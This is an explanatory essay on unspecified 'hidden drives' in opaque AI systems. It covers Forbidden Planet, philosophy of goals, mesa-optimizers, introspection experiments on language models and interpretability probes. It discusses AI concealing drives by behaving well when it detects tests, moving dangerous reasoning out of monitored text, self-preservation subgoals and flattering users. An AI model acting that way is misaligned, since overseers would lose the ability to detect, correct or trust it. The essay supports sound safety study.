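# Hidden drives, or "monsters of the id", in AI systems their builders do not understand

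## The film, the worry and the three kinds of system

An artificial intelligence (AI) system has a hidden drive if it persistently steers towards some outcome across many situations and its builders neither specified this tendency nor noticed it. The worry is about opaque systems, which people can make and run but whose behaviour they cannot explain or predict from the inner workings. Neural networks, the technology behind today's chatbots, are the main example. They get their abilities from training, whereas older software got them from instructions that an engineer wrote. Artificial evolution also produces opaque systems, by breeding programs and keeping the best of many random variants. The third kind is whole-brain emulation, which would copy a particular person's brain into a computer but has not been achieved for a human being.

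The nickname "monsters of the id" comes from *Forbidden Planet*, a 1956 science fiction film about a machine that gives physical force to wishes its makers did not know they had. The film introduces the subject well, but its problem differs from the AI one in an important way.

### The Krell machine

In the 23rd century, a starship lands on the planet Altair IV to find out what became of an expedition that arrived twenty years earlier. The crew find one survivor, the philologist Edward Morbius, living with his daughter and a robot servant, Robby. Morbius tells them that an unseen force killed everyone else. He has spent the two decades studying the Krell, the planet's former inhabitants. By his account, they had abolished crime, sickness and insanity, but all died in a single night 200,000 years ago, on the brink of their greatest achievement. That achievement is a machine that still runs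 under the desert, a cube twenty miles on a side with more than 9,000 thermonuclear reactors. For much of the film, nobody knows what it is for.

Then an invisible creature starts killing the crew. The ship's doctor tries a Krell device that boosts the intellect, and he works out the cause before the device kills him. The cube reads thoughts and turns them into solid matter anywhere on the planet, including thoughts the thinker is unaware of. The Krell had built it to be free of tools, but it also acted on their buried hatreds. The new creature comes from Morbius, who had used the same device years before. It killed his own expedition, and now it is killing the newcomers. At one point it vanishes when his daughter's screams wake him.

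Morbius refuses to believe this when the ship's commander tells him, and his denial is sincere. He has no access to the part of himself that is doing the killing, so even a completely honest interview with him would not have revealed it. He orders Robby to destroy the creature, but the robot recognises it as Morbius and shuts down because its programming forbids killing a human. Morbius accepts that the creature is his own only after it has melted through the laboratory doors. He then disowns it, and before he dies he has the commander set the planet to explode.

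The machine never malfunctions. In *Forbidden Planet*, an Open Forum essay for the film's seventieth anniversary, Cameron Shackell, an academic at the Queensland University of Technology, stresses that the Krell "destroyed themselves because their machines succeeded". Larry Klaes (2017), in *Creating Our Own Final Frontier*, suggests that the Krell missed the danger because a million years of orderly life had put them out of touch with their animal origins and left them too sure of themselves to imagine that their own work could hurt them.

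The id comes from Sigmund Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis, who in 1923 divided the mind into an id, an ego and a superego. The id holds instinctual urges, which press for immediate satisfaction regardless of reality or morals and operate outside awareness. The ego deals with the world as it is and keeps the urges in check, and the superego holds the rules a person has absorbed from parents and society. Freud's id includes appetites of every kind, but the film's scriptwriter, Cyril Hume, kept mainly the violence, and his characters talk of "subconscious hate and lust for destruction". The argument about AI does not depend on whether Freud was right. The film takes from him the idea that an agent can have strong urges, sincerely deny them, and still act on them.

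### Whose id?

Steven Harris (2001), in *The Return of the Krell Machine*, used the film to think about superhuman AI at a time when few people took the prospect seriously. He split the Krell's invention into two technologies that he expected within a few generations. One was nanotechnology, with molecule-sized machines that could build almost any object to order. The other was computers that designed better computers until they surpassed human intelligence. His main question was whether "our Freudian Ids" are ready for that much power, so the monsters in his essay, as in the film, come from the users.

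Harris raises the question of the machines' own aims only briefly, and he separates what the computers may want from "what we desire from the genie." His argument about the computers has aged well. He says that people do not know how to directly program a mind better than their own. If the machines program themselves by learning, people will not fully understand the result, and so will not be able to control it perfectly or predict what it does. He also puts little faith in fixed rules like Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which restrain Robby in the film, because a machine that can rewire itself can get around them. His example, Deep Blue, is weaker. He describes the IBM computer, which beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, as a self-learning machine whose programmers were not sure how it had come to play so well. Deep Blue owed most of its strength to brute-force search and to rules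 for judging positions that its engineers had largely designed by hand.

Harris never claims that evolved or scanned minds would have monsters of the id. If anything, he suggests the opposite about scanned minds, since he mentions transferring a mind to a mechanical body as an option for people tired of the flesh and its emotions. But he also expects copies detailed enough to preserve memories and learning, and such a copy would presumably preserve the person's temper too.

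Shackell's essay, a quarter of a century later, still places the id in the users. He suggests reading AI as "amplified id", human appetite made more powerful by machines. Ruby Thelot, in *The AI Apocalypse*, instead finds repressed material in the people who warn about AI, and treats their predictions of doom as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties". That may be true of some predictions, but it doesn't show whether AI systems have hidden drives. It is unclear who first used the film's phrase for drives that belong to an AI system itself.

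The Krell machine has no aims of its own and carries out whatever its users wish. Any remedy therefore lies with the users, who could learn more about themselves or build in a check on which wishes the machine carries out. In the AI worry, the id is in the system instead. The users' wishes may be harmless while the system pursues something else, so greater self-knowledge among users would not help.

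An AI system's drives need not resemble human ones either. Humans have rage and lust because they descend from animals that needed both, and a neural network has no such ancestry. Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* argues that AI systems never went through natural selection, never needed a survival instinct, and can therefore serve whatever goals people set. This is a good reason not to expect a chatbot to have the Krell's particular drives, but it does not show that the chatbot will have the goals people set, because training might also produce drives. The argument also does not cover systems that engineers breed by artificial selection.

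A copied human brain would contain a human id, so the film's problem and the AI problem would be the same. In *The Iron Law Of Intelligence* (2023), John Tooby, a founder of evolutionary psychology, described the brain's architecture as a set of evolved programs. He thought that anyone who wants to build humanlike minds would do well to characterise those programs first. If he was right, a faithful copy would inherit the programs along with the memories, even if its builders had not characterised them.

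### How each kind of system comes about

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its input, such as a photograph, a customer's records or a passage of text, is represented as numbers. Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable* describes these numbers passing from layer to layer, with a simple transformation at each step. The output depends on the weights, which are numbers inside the network that start out more or less random. Large models have billions of them. Engineers choose a training objective, which is the score that training tries to improve. A standard procedure then calculates whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would improve the score, adjusts them all, and repeats this a very large number of times. For a language model, the first stage is pretraining on text. The network receives a passage and assigns a probability to each possible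 next word or piece of a word. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the one that actually came next, which is 4.6 for a probability of 1 in 100, 0.7 for an even chance and 0 for certainty. Engineers don't supply the rules of grammar or the writer's intentions, but training builds whatever helps with the prediction into the weights, in a form that nobody chose.

Reinforcement learning usually follows. The network produces many attempts at a task, a person or a program scores them, and the procedure adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Come About?*, the scientist and novelist David Brin calls reward the equivalent of pleasure, but then says that the machine feels nothing and only acquires a growing bias to repeat some pattern of behaviour. This correction is important because reward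 is a signal for changing weights. It does not determine whether the network comes to pursue the reward itself, what the engineers wanted the reward to measure, or something else that happened to go along with both during training.

An evolutionary algorithm starts with a population of candidates, which may be programs, shapes for a machine part, or whole neural networks. It ranks them with a scoring rule, drops the worst, and copies the best with random changes, sometimes combining two good ones. It repeats this for hundreds or thousands of generations, and doesn't need a procedure for adjusting weights. The builder writes the rules for scoring and variation, but doesn't have to read the winning designs. Brin calls the general form just a kind of heuristic search, which looks for good solutions without checking every possibility. The ambitious version would let artificial creatures compete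 in a simulated world until intelligence appeared. He thinks this would take massively more computing power than the other approaches, because the world and all its competitors have to run together. A drive to survive would be unsurprising in this version, because the process selects for survival.

Copying a brain would mean scanning it in enough detail to record what makes it that particular brain, then running a computer model of the result. The basic map is the connectome, which records the neurons and their connections. Harris thought that the irreplaceable information lies in those connections and in the fine modification of proteins at the synapses, the junctions where neurons meet. He thought much of the rest could be generic, just as a copy of a player piano needs the right holes in its scroll but not the same paint. Brin is less sure that the synapse is the right level. He points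 to hints that each neuron may carry out a hundred, a thousand or far more computations of its own each time a synapse fires, in which case a map of the connections would leave out most of the computation. He cites OpenWorm, a project to simulate a roundworm with 302 neurons, as a first step.

Brin also reports the economist Robin Hanson's view, in the 2016 book *The Age of Em*, that intelligence is too complex for any approach to succeed except copying the one kind people know works. The progress of trained networks since then is strong evidence against that forecast. But his reasoning does show why a copied brain belongs among the opaque systems, since copying appeals to people because they don't have to understand the original.

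### Why the route matters

Brin's larger claim is that the character of an artificial mind, including how hard it would be to give it humanlike ethics, depends on how it came about. He lists six routes:

- logic, algorithms and explicit stores of knowledge
- neural networks and artificial evolution, which he groups together
- emergence, in which many simple components add up to a mind that nobody set out to build
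- emulation of the human brain
- amplification of the intelligence that people and animals already have
- robots that grow up in human homes, as children do

The list is informal, and Brin does not work out a set of drives for each route, but it raises the question of where an unplanned drive could come from in each case. A system of explicit logic leaves comparatively little room for one, since teams of designers mould every part. Emergence leaves the most room. Brin warns that a mind could appear by surprise, with little or no provision for ethical constraint. His chief suspect is the software that banks and funds use for high-frequency trading, whose ethos he calls predatory and insatiable. This is a poor example of a hidden drive, because the greed, however dangerous, is what the software's owners asked for. Brin prefers the robot childhood, because upbringing has worked on billions of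 human beings. But those children were born with evolved brains that were ready to take in an upbringing, and a machine might lack that readiness.

Neural networks and artificial evolution are better treated separately when studying hidden drives. A language model is trained on human writing, which is full of people wanting things, so its most likely unplanned tendencies are imitations of human desires, along with habits that happened to earn reward. An evolved program may not draw on human writing at all. Its tendencies are likely to be whatever helped its ancestors score well or survive, and these could be quite alien. A copied brain would come with ordinary human drives, so psychology would at least offer some idea of what to look for.

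Some drives may arise however a system is made. Brin cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued in *Superintelligence* that even advanced AIs that obey the goals people gave them would probably develop subgoals such as preserving themselves, improving their cognition and acquiring resources, because these make nearly any goal easier to reach. If Bostrom is right, knowing that natural selection did not shape a system is less reassuring than it first seems, at least once the system can plan.

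### The argument in four premises

Without the film, the worry comes down to an argument with four premises:

1. The builders choose a process and do not know what it has produced.
2. The process can produce lasting drives that nobody specified.
3. Such drives can pass the builders' tests unnoticed.
4. A system with enough power and freedom would do serious harm by acting on them.

If all four are true, a developer could test a system with care, find nothing wrong, give it responsibility, and be badly mistaken.

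Few people in the field would reject the first premise outright for neural networks, though they disagree about how far it goes. Henry Abraham, in *Beyond This Point There Be Monsters*, quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying of the "black box" that "you don't fully understand", and that the understanding improves with time. This lack of understanding was already a practical concern in 2017, when, as Brin notes, the American defence research agency DARPA issued contracts for systems that could report on their own inner workings.

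The second premise needs its own evidence, either from how the process works or from actual systems in which someone has found an unplanned drive. People who find the film persuasive tend to skip this step, but the fact that nobody has seen inside a system is no reason to think it has a hidden drive.

The film fits the third premise best, because Morbius would have passed any interview. Brin writes that AI systems that adjust their voices, faces and wording over millions of conversations will become very good at seeming friendly, and that it will be hard to tell what lies underneath. A drive can also go unnoticed without any deception if the tests never include the situation that would reveal it, just as nobody on Altair IV had thought to watch what happened while Morbius slept.

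The fourth premise holds only if the system has power and freedom, which people can in principle withhold. The Krell gave their machine the output of 9,000 reactors and built no way to shut it down. Harris doubted that anyone could withhold freedom from a superhuman system for long, because the contact with the world that made it very useful would probably also let it win over some of its captors. Brin would rely on rival systems to keep one another in check. The premise also depends on what the drive is for. Many unplanned tendencies, such as overusing certain phrases, would be harmless however powerful the system was.

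The second and third premises are about what *can* happen, so the argument supports only the weak conclusion that a disaster is possible. To estimate how likely it is, one would have to multiply three probabilities: that a dangerous drive exists, that it then goes undetected in testing, and that the system then gets the opportunity to act on it and does. For illustration, a half for each gives one in eight, and a tenth for each gives one in a thousand. One also cannot estimate the three separately. A drive that is always visible in the system's behaviour might do the most damage but is also the easiest to catch, while a system capable enough to do great harm may also be capable enough to recognise a test.

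## What would count as a hidden drive

Anyone looking for hidden drives in an AI system needs a way to tell a drive from the many other causes of odd behavior. Ordinary speech doesn't supply one, because people talk about cats, thermostats and chess programs as if they all want things. In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) recalls an electrician who told him that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground.

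### Steering towards an outcome

A drive steers a system towards an outcome in a lasting way, and this shows in the system's behaviour in three ways. The system heads for the outcome from many different starting points. When something blocks its usual route, it finds another. When it has to choose between options, it tends to choose the one that leads to the outcome, even if this somewhat hinders other things it pursues.

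A hunting animal fits this definition. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett describes one that runs, dodges, climbs, digs, swims or keeps still to get food, in response to many kinds of sight, smell and sound. Someone who knows what the animal is after can predict that it will "go after that rabbit somehow", without knowing which muscles it will use. The definition does not mention feelings. A weak tendency that affects only close choices still counts as a drive if it lasts and appears in many situations.

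Several other things can look like a drive on any one occasion:

| Not a drive | Example | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Bug | A hotel program mishandles leap years and double-books rooms | If someone removes the occasion for the error, the program does not find another way to double-book |
| Bias | A hiring model scores applicants from one town too low | It tilts each score, but if recruiters correct for the tilt, the model does nothing to restore it |
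| Reflex | A filter deletes every message that contains a certain word | One kind of trigger produces one kind of response, whether or not the response achieves anything |
| Reward signal | A game-playing network receives points during training | The points change the weights, and they stop when training stops, while the behaviour carries on |
| Subgoal for one task | An assistant hunts for a password because a user asked it to recover an account | The hunt ends when the task does, or when an easier way appears |
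| Role | A chatbot plays a power-hungry king in a story | The ambition ends with the story |

The last two can become drives. A subgoal that a system adopts in almost every task, such as the self-preservation that Bostrom expects, works as a drive in practice. A role that a model plays in nearly every conversation does too, which is why some explanations of bad behaviour in language models are based on personas, the characters a model has learned to play.

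### Four hard cases

Bennett points out that everything a thermostat does can be described more simply without a goal. Its switch closes when the temperature falls to 66 degrees Fahrenheit and opens when it rises to 70. This keeps the room near 68 degrees in all weathers, which sounds like steering from many starting points. He therefore proposes a "unity condition", under which talk of a goal is legitimate only if the goal accounts for a range of behaviour that no single mechanism covers. The thermostat fails this condition. It also fails the test of being blocked, because if someone cuts the wire to the boiler, the switch keeps closing to no effect.

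Bennett treats the condition as a matter of degree. He stresses that it depends on whether a single mechanism exists, not on whether anyone knows of it. By a single mechanism, he means a rule that links one kind of sensory input to one kind of movement. So a network does not have goals merely because its builders cannot explain its behaviour, since such a rule may still produce it. Nor does a network fail the condition merely because all its behaviour comes from the same kind of arithmetic, which is not a rule of this kind.

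The digger wasp *Sphex* is the standard example of a reflex that looks like a purpose. The wasp drags a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it on the threshold, goes in to inspect, and comes out to fetch it. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the threshold and inspects again. The French naturalist Henri Fabre moved one wasp's cricket forty times, and she never pulled it straight in. Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the story famous as proof that insect behaviour is mechanical.

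Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, found that Fabre's 1879 account continues with a second colony of the same species, where the wasps learned after a few trials to drag the cricket straight in. The Peckhams, two later naturalists, had a similar result with an American *Sphex*. A 1931 book reported both outcomes, but cognitive scientists took the story from a popular 1963 book that left out the second. So the inspection is a reflex in some wasps and more flexible in others, and an observer who had visited only one colony would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the species. People who judge an AI system from one striking conversation run the same risk, whether they conclude that it has a drive or that it doesn't.

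A chatbot that praises every poem a user shows it is harder to classify. It may have a habit of opening with a compliment because such replies scored well in training. It may have a bias that makes it rate users' poems too highly. Or it may steer towards the user's approval, usually through praise. A tester could pose as a user who clearly dislikes compliments and respects people who find fault. If the praise is a habit, it would continue, but a system that steers towards approval would start finding fault with the poems.

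Even then, the chatbot might be obliging a user who seems to want criticism. It is more revealing to look at cases where pleasing users conflicts with helping them, as when someone is about to sign a bad contract and clearly hopes to hear that it is fine. If the chatbot kept finding ways to please users across many such cases, and gave up accuracy to do it, "a drive for approval" would be a fair description.

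The fourth case comes from Dennett's book *Brainstorms* (1978). The designer of a chess program told him what was wrong with a rival program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." People often retell this as the program wanting its queen out. The remark was useful, since an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. But nothing in the program amounted to a statement that the queen should come out early. The philosopher Robert Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, worked through what might have been going on:

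- The program might have a rule to deploy whichever piece it currently rates highest. Early in the game that is the queen, so the program constructs the goal of deploying her during play, although no programmer wrote it down. Cummins thinks such accidents are all too easy to produce, and finds this version boring.
- The program might consider low-rated pieces first and turn to the queen only if no other move scores well. If the scoring favours aggressive moves, which are scarce in the opening, it will turn to the queen too soon.
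- The program might use poor tactics for controlling the centre. Good opponents exploit them until only the queen can protect the knights. In this version, Cummins says, the goal is really the opponent's, and the early queen is an "unintended, unexpected, and perhaps even unnoticed artifact".
- A programmer might have written an instruction to bring the queen out early. The program would then carry out the instruction without representing it, much as a rubber band stretches when someone pulls it. The programmer held the belief, and the program does not.

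These versions make different predictions. Against a weak opponent who leaves the knights alone, the program would stop bringing its queen out early if poor central tactics were the cause, but would keep doing so if a programmer had ordered it. Only the version in which the program constructs a goal comes close to a drive, and only if the program then looks for ways round its own pawns when they block the queen. In the other versions the program has a predictable weakness, which its rival's designer described in the language of belief because that was the shortest way to say what would happen.

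### Does a drive have to be something inside?

In what Dennett calls the intentional stance, an observer treats a thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. Dennett thinks a system has beliefs and desires if this method reliably predicts a lot of its behaviour, and that there is nothing more to having them.

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Dennett wrote that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to explain and predict it. Ten years later he insisted that whether the method succeeds is an objective fact, so drives need not exist only in the observer's mind. He considers a lectern that supposedly believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. The lectern does stay, but everyone already knew it would, so attributing the belief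 and desire to it adds no predictive power.

Dennett also imagines Martians who can predict the movement of every particle in a stockbroker's body as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. They would miss a real pattern if they didn't see that countless other finger movements and sounds would have placed the same order. Dennett counts the thermostat as the most minimal case of such a pattern, while Bennett excludes it. Dennett sees no magic moment between a thermostat and a person, only more and richer connections to the world.

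On the opposing view, a drive must be an internal state that causes behaviour, so that someone could in principle find the state and change the behaviour by changing it. Dennett himself allows for this. He considers it proven that talk of beliefs and desires picks out a real pattern in behaviour. He also expects some version of a second claim to prove correct, that a matching pattern inside the brain produces the one in behaviour, but he denies that this is obvious. Cummins is stricter, holding that a system has a belief only if it contains a representation that it can reason from and revise in the light of evidence.

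The strictest criterion comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. This definition depends on the algorithm the system runs, so behaviour alone cannot show whether a system meets it. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimizer, because its designer, not the cap, did the searching.

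Training is an optimizer in this sense, because it searches through possible weights for those that do well on the training objective. The network it finds may sometimes be an optimizer too. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer, from the Greek for "below", and call the objective that guides its search a mesa-objective. They distinguish this from the behavioural objective, which an ideal observer would infer from everything the system does. Even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective, which is to behave like a bottle cap, but attributing it to the cap is as uninformative as attributing to the lectern a desire to stay put.

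A network's internals matter because its training reward may not reveal what it pursues. Suppose, for example, a network learns to find its way through mazes where every door is red, with a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. A network that pursues doors would earn the same reward as one that pursues red things. The difference would appear only in a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, where the second network would skilfully make its way to a red object instead of a door.

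A follower of Dennett can reply that this is still a difference in behaviour, which anyone could discover by building the new maze. That is true of mazes, but nobody can test every situation that a widely used system will meet, and the dangerous ones may be impossible to stage safely. Someone who could read the objective from the network's internals would not have to wait for the blue door. The two sides therefore disagree more about what a drive consists of than about what it does.

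The strict definition leaves out any system that steers persistently without searching. Thousands of learned habits, none of which represents a goal, might together push towards one outcome and get round most obstacles. That outcome could be harmful even though the system had no explicit objective. Hubinger and colleagues admit that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to pursue a coherent objective. It makes more sense to define a drive by its behaviour and to treat an internal cause, when someone finds one, as evidence about how the system will act in untested situations. Whether training tends to produce learned optimizers is a separate question.

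This definition will not clearly settle every case. In *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy argued that concepts like belief have meaning only within approximate theories, and lose it when someone demands a precise test for every possible state of the world. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay that applies Dennett to AI safety, recommends asking how much sense it makes to treat a system as an agent, instead of whether it is one.

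### Hidden from whom

A drive can be hidden because nobody specified it, because the builders have not noticed it, or because the system leaves it out when it describes itself. It may be hidden in only one of these ways. If a company discovers that its chatbot steers towards approval, the builders have noticed the drive, but nobody specified it, and the chatbot may still deny it. A model might also describe a tendency accurately if asked, but its builders might never ask.

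The worry about hidden drives requires the first two conditions. A drive that engineers chose may be a terrible idea, but it does not surprise them, and they can at least try to remove a drive they have noticed. Failure of self-report makes the problem worse because it removes the easiest method of detection, as it did with Morbius.

Concealment is a stronger claim than any of these. A system conceals a drive if it acts to keep people from finding out about it, for example by behaving well whenever it detects a test. The system would need some representation of what its builders are looking for, and would have to act on that representation. Neither the wasp nor the chess program conceals anything, so a drive going unnoticed for a long time is not evidence that the system was hiding it.

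### Can a model report what is going on inside it?

A language model's plausible account of its motives may only imitate the way people write about theirs, and may have no connection with what produced the behaviour. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Jack Lindsey, 2026) therefore sets four conditions for genuine introspection. The model's description of its internal state must be accurate. The description must depend causally on that state, so that a different state would have produced a different description. The model must not have inferred the description from its own earlier output. Finally, the model must have internally represented the fact that it was in that state before describing it, so a tendency to say "love" that simply produces the sentence "I am thinking about love" doesn't count.

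Lindsey, who works at the AI company Anthropic, tested this by planting a "thought" in a model and asking about it. He asked the model to tell him about each of 50 random words and recorded its activations, the numbers the network computes as it works. For each word, he subtracted the average activations for other words, which left a pattern that stood for one concept. He then added the pattern to the model's activations, told the model that researchers might be injecting thoughts, and asked whether it detected one. The model succeeded if it said yes before mentioning the word and also named the concept.

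Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, succeeded in about 20% of trials when Lindsey used the most effective layer and strength. It never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. To check whether the injection merely made the model more likely to say yes, Lindsey also asked unrelated questions whose answer was no, and he found no increase in wrong answers. The model also wasn't reporting detections just so that it could talk about the word, since it still succeeded 18% of the time when he invited it to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing.

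This is good evidence of some introspection, but the failures are more informative about hidden drives. In one trial, Lindsey injected the concept "ocean" and the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The concept shaped the reply even though the model denied detecting it. The model also did much worse when Lindsey left out the explanation of what to look for and only asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual. Just 2 of 50 replies then suggested introspection. Someone searching for an unknown drive likewise can't tell the model what it might find.

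In another experiment, on intentions, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's side of a conversation and then asked the model about it. Normally the model said the word was an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into its activations from before the word appeared, the model said it had intended the word. Its claims about its intentions therefore depended on its internal state. They were also easy to make false, since the injection led the model to take responsibility for a word it had not chosen.

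*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), by a team from the Anthropic Fellows Program, MIT and elsewhere, examines how models with public weights detect injected thoughts, and traces the ability to a late stage of training. After pretraining alone, Google's Gemma 3 produced reports of an injected thought about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In another model, OLMo, real detection first appeared after training on pairs of answers with one marked as better, and training it to imitate good answers did not produce the ability.

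The team also found that the model answers "no" by default. Some internal features respond to the disturbance and, when active enough, suppress the features that produce a denial. When the team removed the pattern of activity associated with refusing requests, Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while its false alarm rate rose from zero to 7.3%. A small trained adjustment raised detection by 75 percentage points without adding false alarms. Models may therefore be able to report more than they usually do, so a denial is weak evidence that nothing is there.

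Lindsey's 20% is not an estimate of how often a model would report a drive, because an injected concept is a brief disturbance created by researchers, while a drive is a lasting disposition built into the weights. Lindsey mentions earlier studies in which models could identify tendencies they had learned in training, but says that most of this work did not compare the models' claims with their internal activations. A model's reliability also depends on the character it is playing. In the 2026 experiments, Gemma was most reliable as the standard assistant, and it gave false detections when the researchers framed the exchange as a story.

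### What survives of Freud

The word "id" suggests a conscious mind and a force, repression, that keeps unacceptable wishes out of it. The worry about AI requires neither, because a system without consciousness could still steer towards an outcome and describe itself wrongly. Lindsey deliberately leaves aside whether models have subjective experience, and his results don't depend on the answer. The comparison with Morbius still holds in that he honestly denies what he is doing.

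On Dennett's account, there is also no need to settle what such a system "really" wants. He says that when people deceive themselves, the intentional stance gives no stable answer about what they believe, and there may be no fact of the matter. Perhaps there is also no answer to whether Morbius really wanted the crew dead, but the crew would have been right to worry about the creature either way.

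Gemma's default "no" is probably a side effect of teaching the model to deny having thoughts and inner states. It looks a little like repression, since it blocks reports that the model can otherwise make, but there is no sign that it protects any particular wish. Benson-Tilsen's essay *Secret* (2025) describes something closer to Freud's idea, in which developers read a model's written reasoning and train it to stop writing down dangerous plans. Most of the model's computation happens in its activations. If dangerous thoughts are also useful for the model's tasks, Benson-Tilsen argues, training will tend to move them out of the text without getting rid of them.

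He argues more broadly that a mind consists of many parts, some of which may come to steer the whole. In his story, an island's prime minister appoints a talented deputy. She gains control because she arrives with abilities the prime minister lacks, other departments come to rely on her, and she builds up her own staff. When parliament starts to monitor her, she works through an assistant whom nobody is watching. In an AI system, the deputy would be a part of the network, or one of several models working together, that had proved good at its job. He concludes that because control can shift like this, nobody can reliably say which parts determine what the system wants, and developers who instil values in one part may find that another is in charge.

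The story shows how a drive in one part could spread its influence, but it doesn't explain where the drive comes from, because the deputy has projects of her own from her first day in office. Benson-Tilsen gives no comparable reason to think that the part of a network that does arithmetic or writes code well would have goals beyond its task. He offers an analogy and reports no experiments, so the essay describes a possibility without showing how likely it is.

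A hidden drive can also belong to the whole network rather than to one part of it. Hubinger and colleagues use "mesa-optimizer" to mean the network itself, running a certain kind of algorithm, and they warn readers not to picture a smaller agent that has emerged inside it. Earlier writers had called the same danger "optimization daemons", a term Hubinger and colleagues hoped to replace because it made the optimizer sound too much like a person.

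## What it means not to understand a network

The builders of a large model know a great deal about it. The first premise of the worry, that builders choose a process and do not know what it has produced, is therefore too strong if taken literally. But they do lack a particular kind of knowledge, and they have begun to acquire some of it.

*How the machine 'thinks'* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three reasons why a system such as a spam filter or a credit score can be opaque. Its owner may keep it secret. The person looking at it may lack the technical skill to understand it. Or the system may combine so many variables, in ways that training arrived at only because they worked, that its workings don't correspond to any reasoning a person could follow. If a bank published its credit model and a rejected applicant learned to program, this third problem would remain, both for the applicant and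 for the bank's own engineers.

Several of the leading AI companies keep the weights of their best models secret, which hinders outside investigators. But the worry about hidden drives concerns the builders, who have both the weights and the expertise and whose problem is instead the mismatch.

### Making, explaining and predicting

Builders know how they made a network because they chose its layout, training data and training objective, and they can repeat the process. They can also record every number the network computes. In AFP's *Inner workings of AI an enigma* (2025), Mark Crovella, a computer scientist at Boston University, compares this to having an instrument on every neuron in a brain. He thinks researchers still need the right way to analyze this data.

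To know what a network computes, its builders would have to know what its numbers stand for and how they combine to produce an answer. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares illustrate the gap with a car's differential, the gears that let two wheels on the same axle turn at different speeds, in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* This is part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their book arguing that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Someone who asks how a differential works does not want to hear about quantum fields, even though physics governs every atom in it. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast modern AI with Deep Blue, whose engineers could have explained the entire meaning of any number in the program and predicted with some confidence what would happen if they changed it.

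People can often predict what a network will do in a new case even when they can't explain why. Anyone who has used a chatbot for a week knows that it will answer a French question in French, and developers learn more by testing a model on thousands of examples. Their predictions are least reliable in situations unlike the ones they tested. In 2024, for instance, users discovered that leading chatbots would answer that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9, although they could do much harder arithmetic. With hidden drives, failing to predict what a network will do is more dangerous than failing to explain it.

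### What developers admit

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". He called this lack of understanding essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. That may be a slight exaggeration, since farmers bred wheat and dogs for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes. Amodei compares training to growing a plant. The grower supplies water, light and a trellis, which determine roughly where the plant goes, but nobody can predict its exact shape.

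Amodei was arguing for more work on interpretability, which his company had made a priority, so he had a reason to stress the problem. But researchers at rival companies agreed. Leo Gao of OpenAI said in 2024 that it was quite accurate to say people don't understand how neural networks work. Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the insides of language models, told AFP that fully understanding a large one was somewhat like trying to fully understand the human brain.

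The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz made the best-known claim to the contrary. If Anyone Builds It recounts that the firm told the US president in 2023, and later the UK Parliament, that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem. The firm's co-signatories included Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, and the programmer John Carmack. Nanda replied that almost any machine learning researcher should have known the statement was false. Carmack said he hadn't proofread it, and that it was "clearly incorrect, but I don't care much about that issue". Martin Casado, a partner at the firm who had made the same claim at a US Senate forum, also conceded under pressure that it wasn't true. This account comes from opponents of the firm's position, but it quotes the people involved, and no serious technical defence of the claim seems to exist.

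### Four ways of looking inside

Most interpretability methods start from a network's activations, the long list of numbers that each layer produces for every word or piece of a word.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on this activity. Suppose they want to know whether a network registers that a sentence is in the past tense. They run many past-tense and present-tense sentences through it and record the activity. Real lists contain thousands of numbers, but suppose these contain only three and average (2, 0, 5) for the past tense and (2, 3, 1) for the present. Subtracting the second average from the first gives (0, −3, 4). To score a sentence, the researchers multiply each of its three numbers by the corresponding number in this difference and add up the results. The past-tense average scores 20 and the present-tense average scores −5, so they can set the dividing line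 halfway, at 7.5. A new sentence with activity (1, 1, 4) scores 13, which is above the line, so the probe classifies it as past tense.

Probes take little compute and are often accurate, but they detect only what somebody thought to look for. They may also pick up information in the network that doesn't affect its answers.

A sparse autoencoder doesn't need a list of concepts in advance. It addresses a problem Amodei describes from Anthropic's early work on language models, where most single neurons responded to an incoherent mixture of words and ideas. This happens because of superposition, in which the network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern spread over several neurons.

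A network with two neurons might have to represent three concepts. It could represent dogs as (1, 0), Paris as (−0.5, 0.87) and anger as (−0.5, −0.87), three arrows pointing in evenly spaced directions. If a researcher records the activity (−1, 1.74), one explanation is Paris at strength 2. But the three arrows add up to zero, so Paris at strength 3 with dogs and anger at strength 1 each would give the same numbers. Most passages of text are about only a few things, so the explanation with the fewest active concepts is the best guess.

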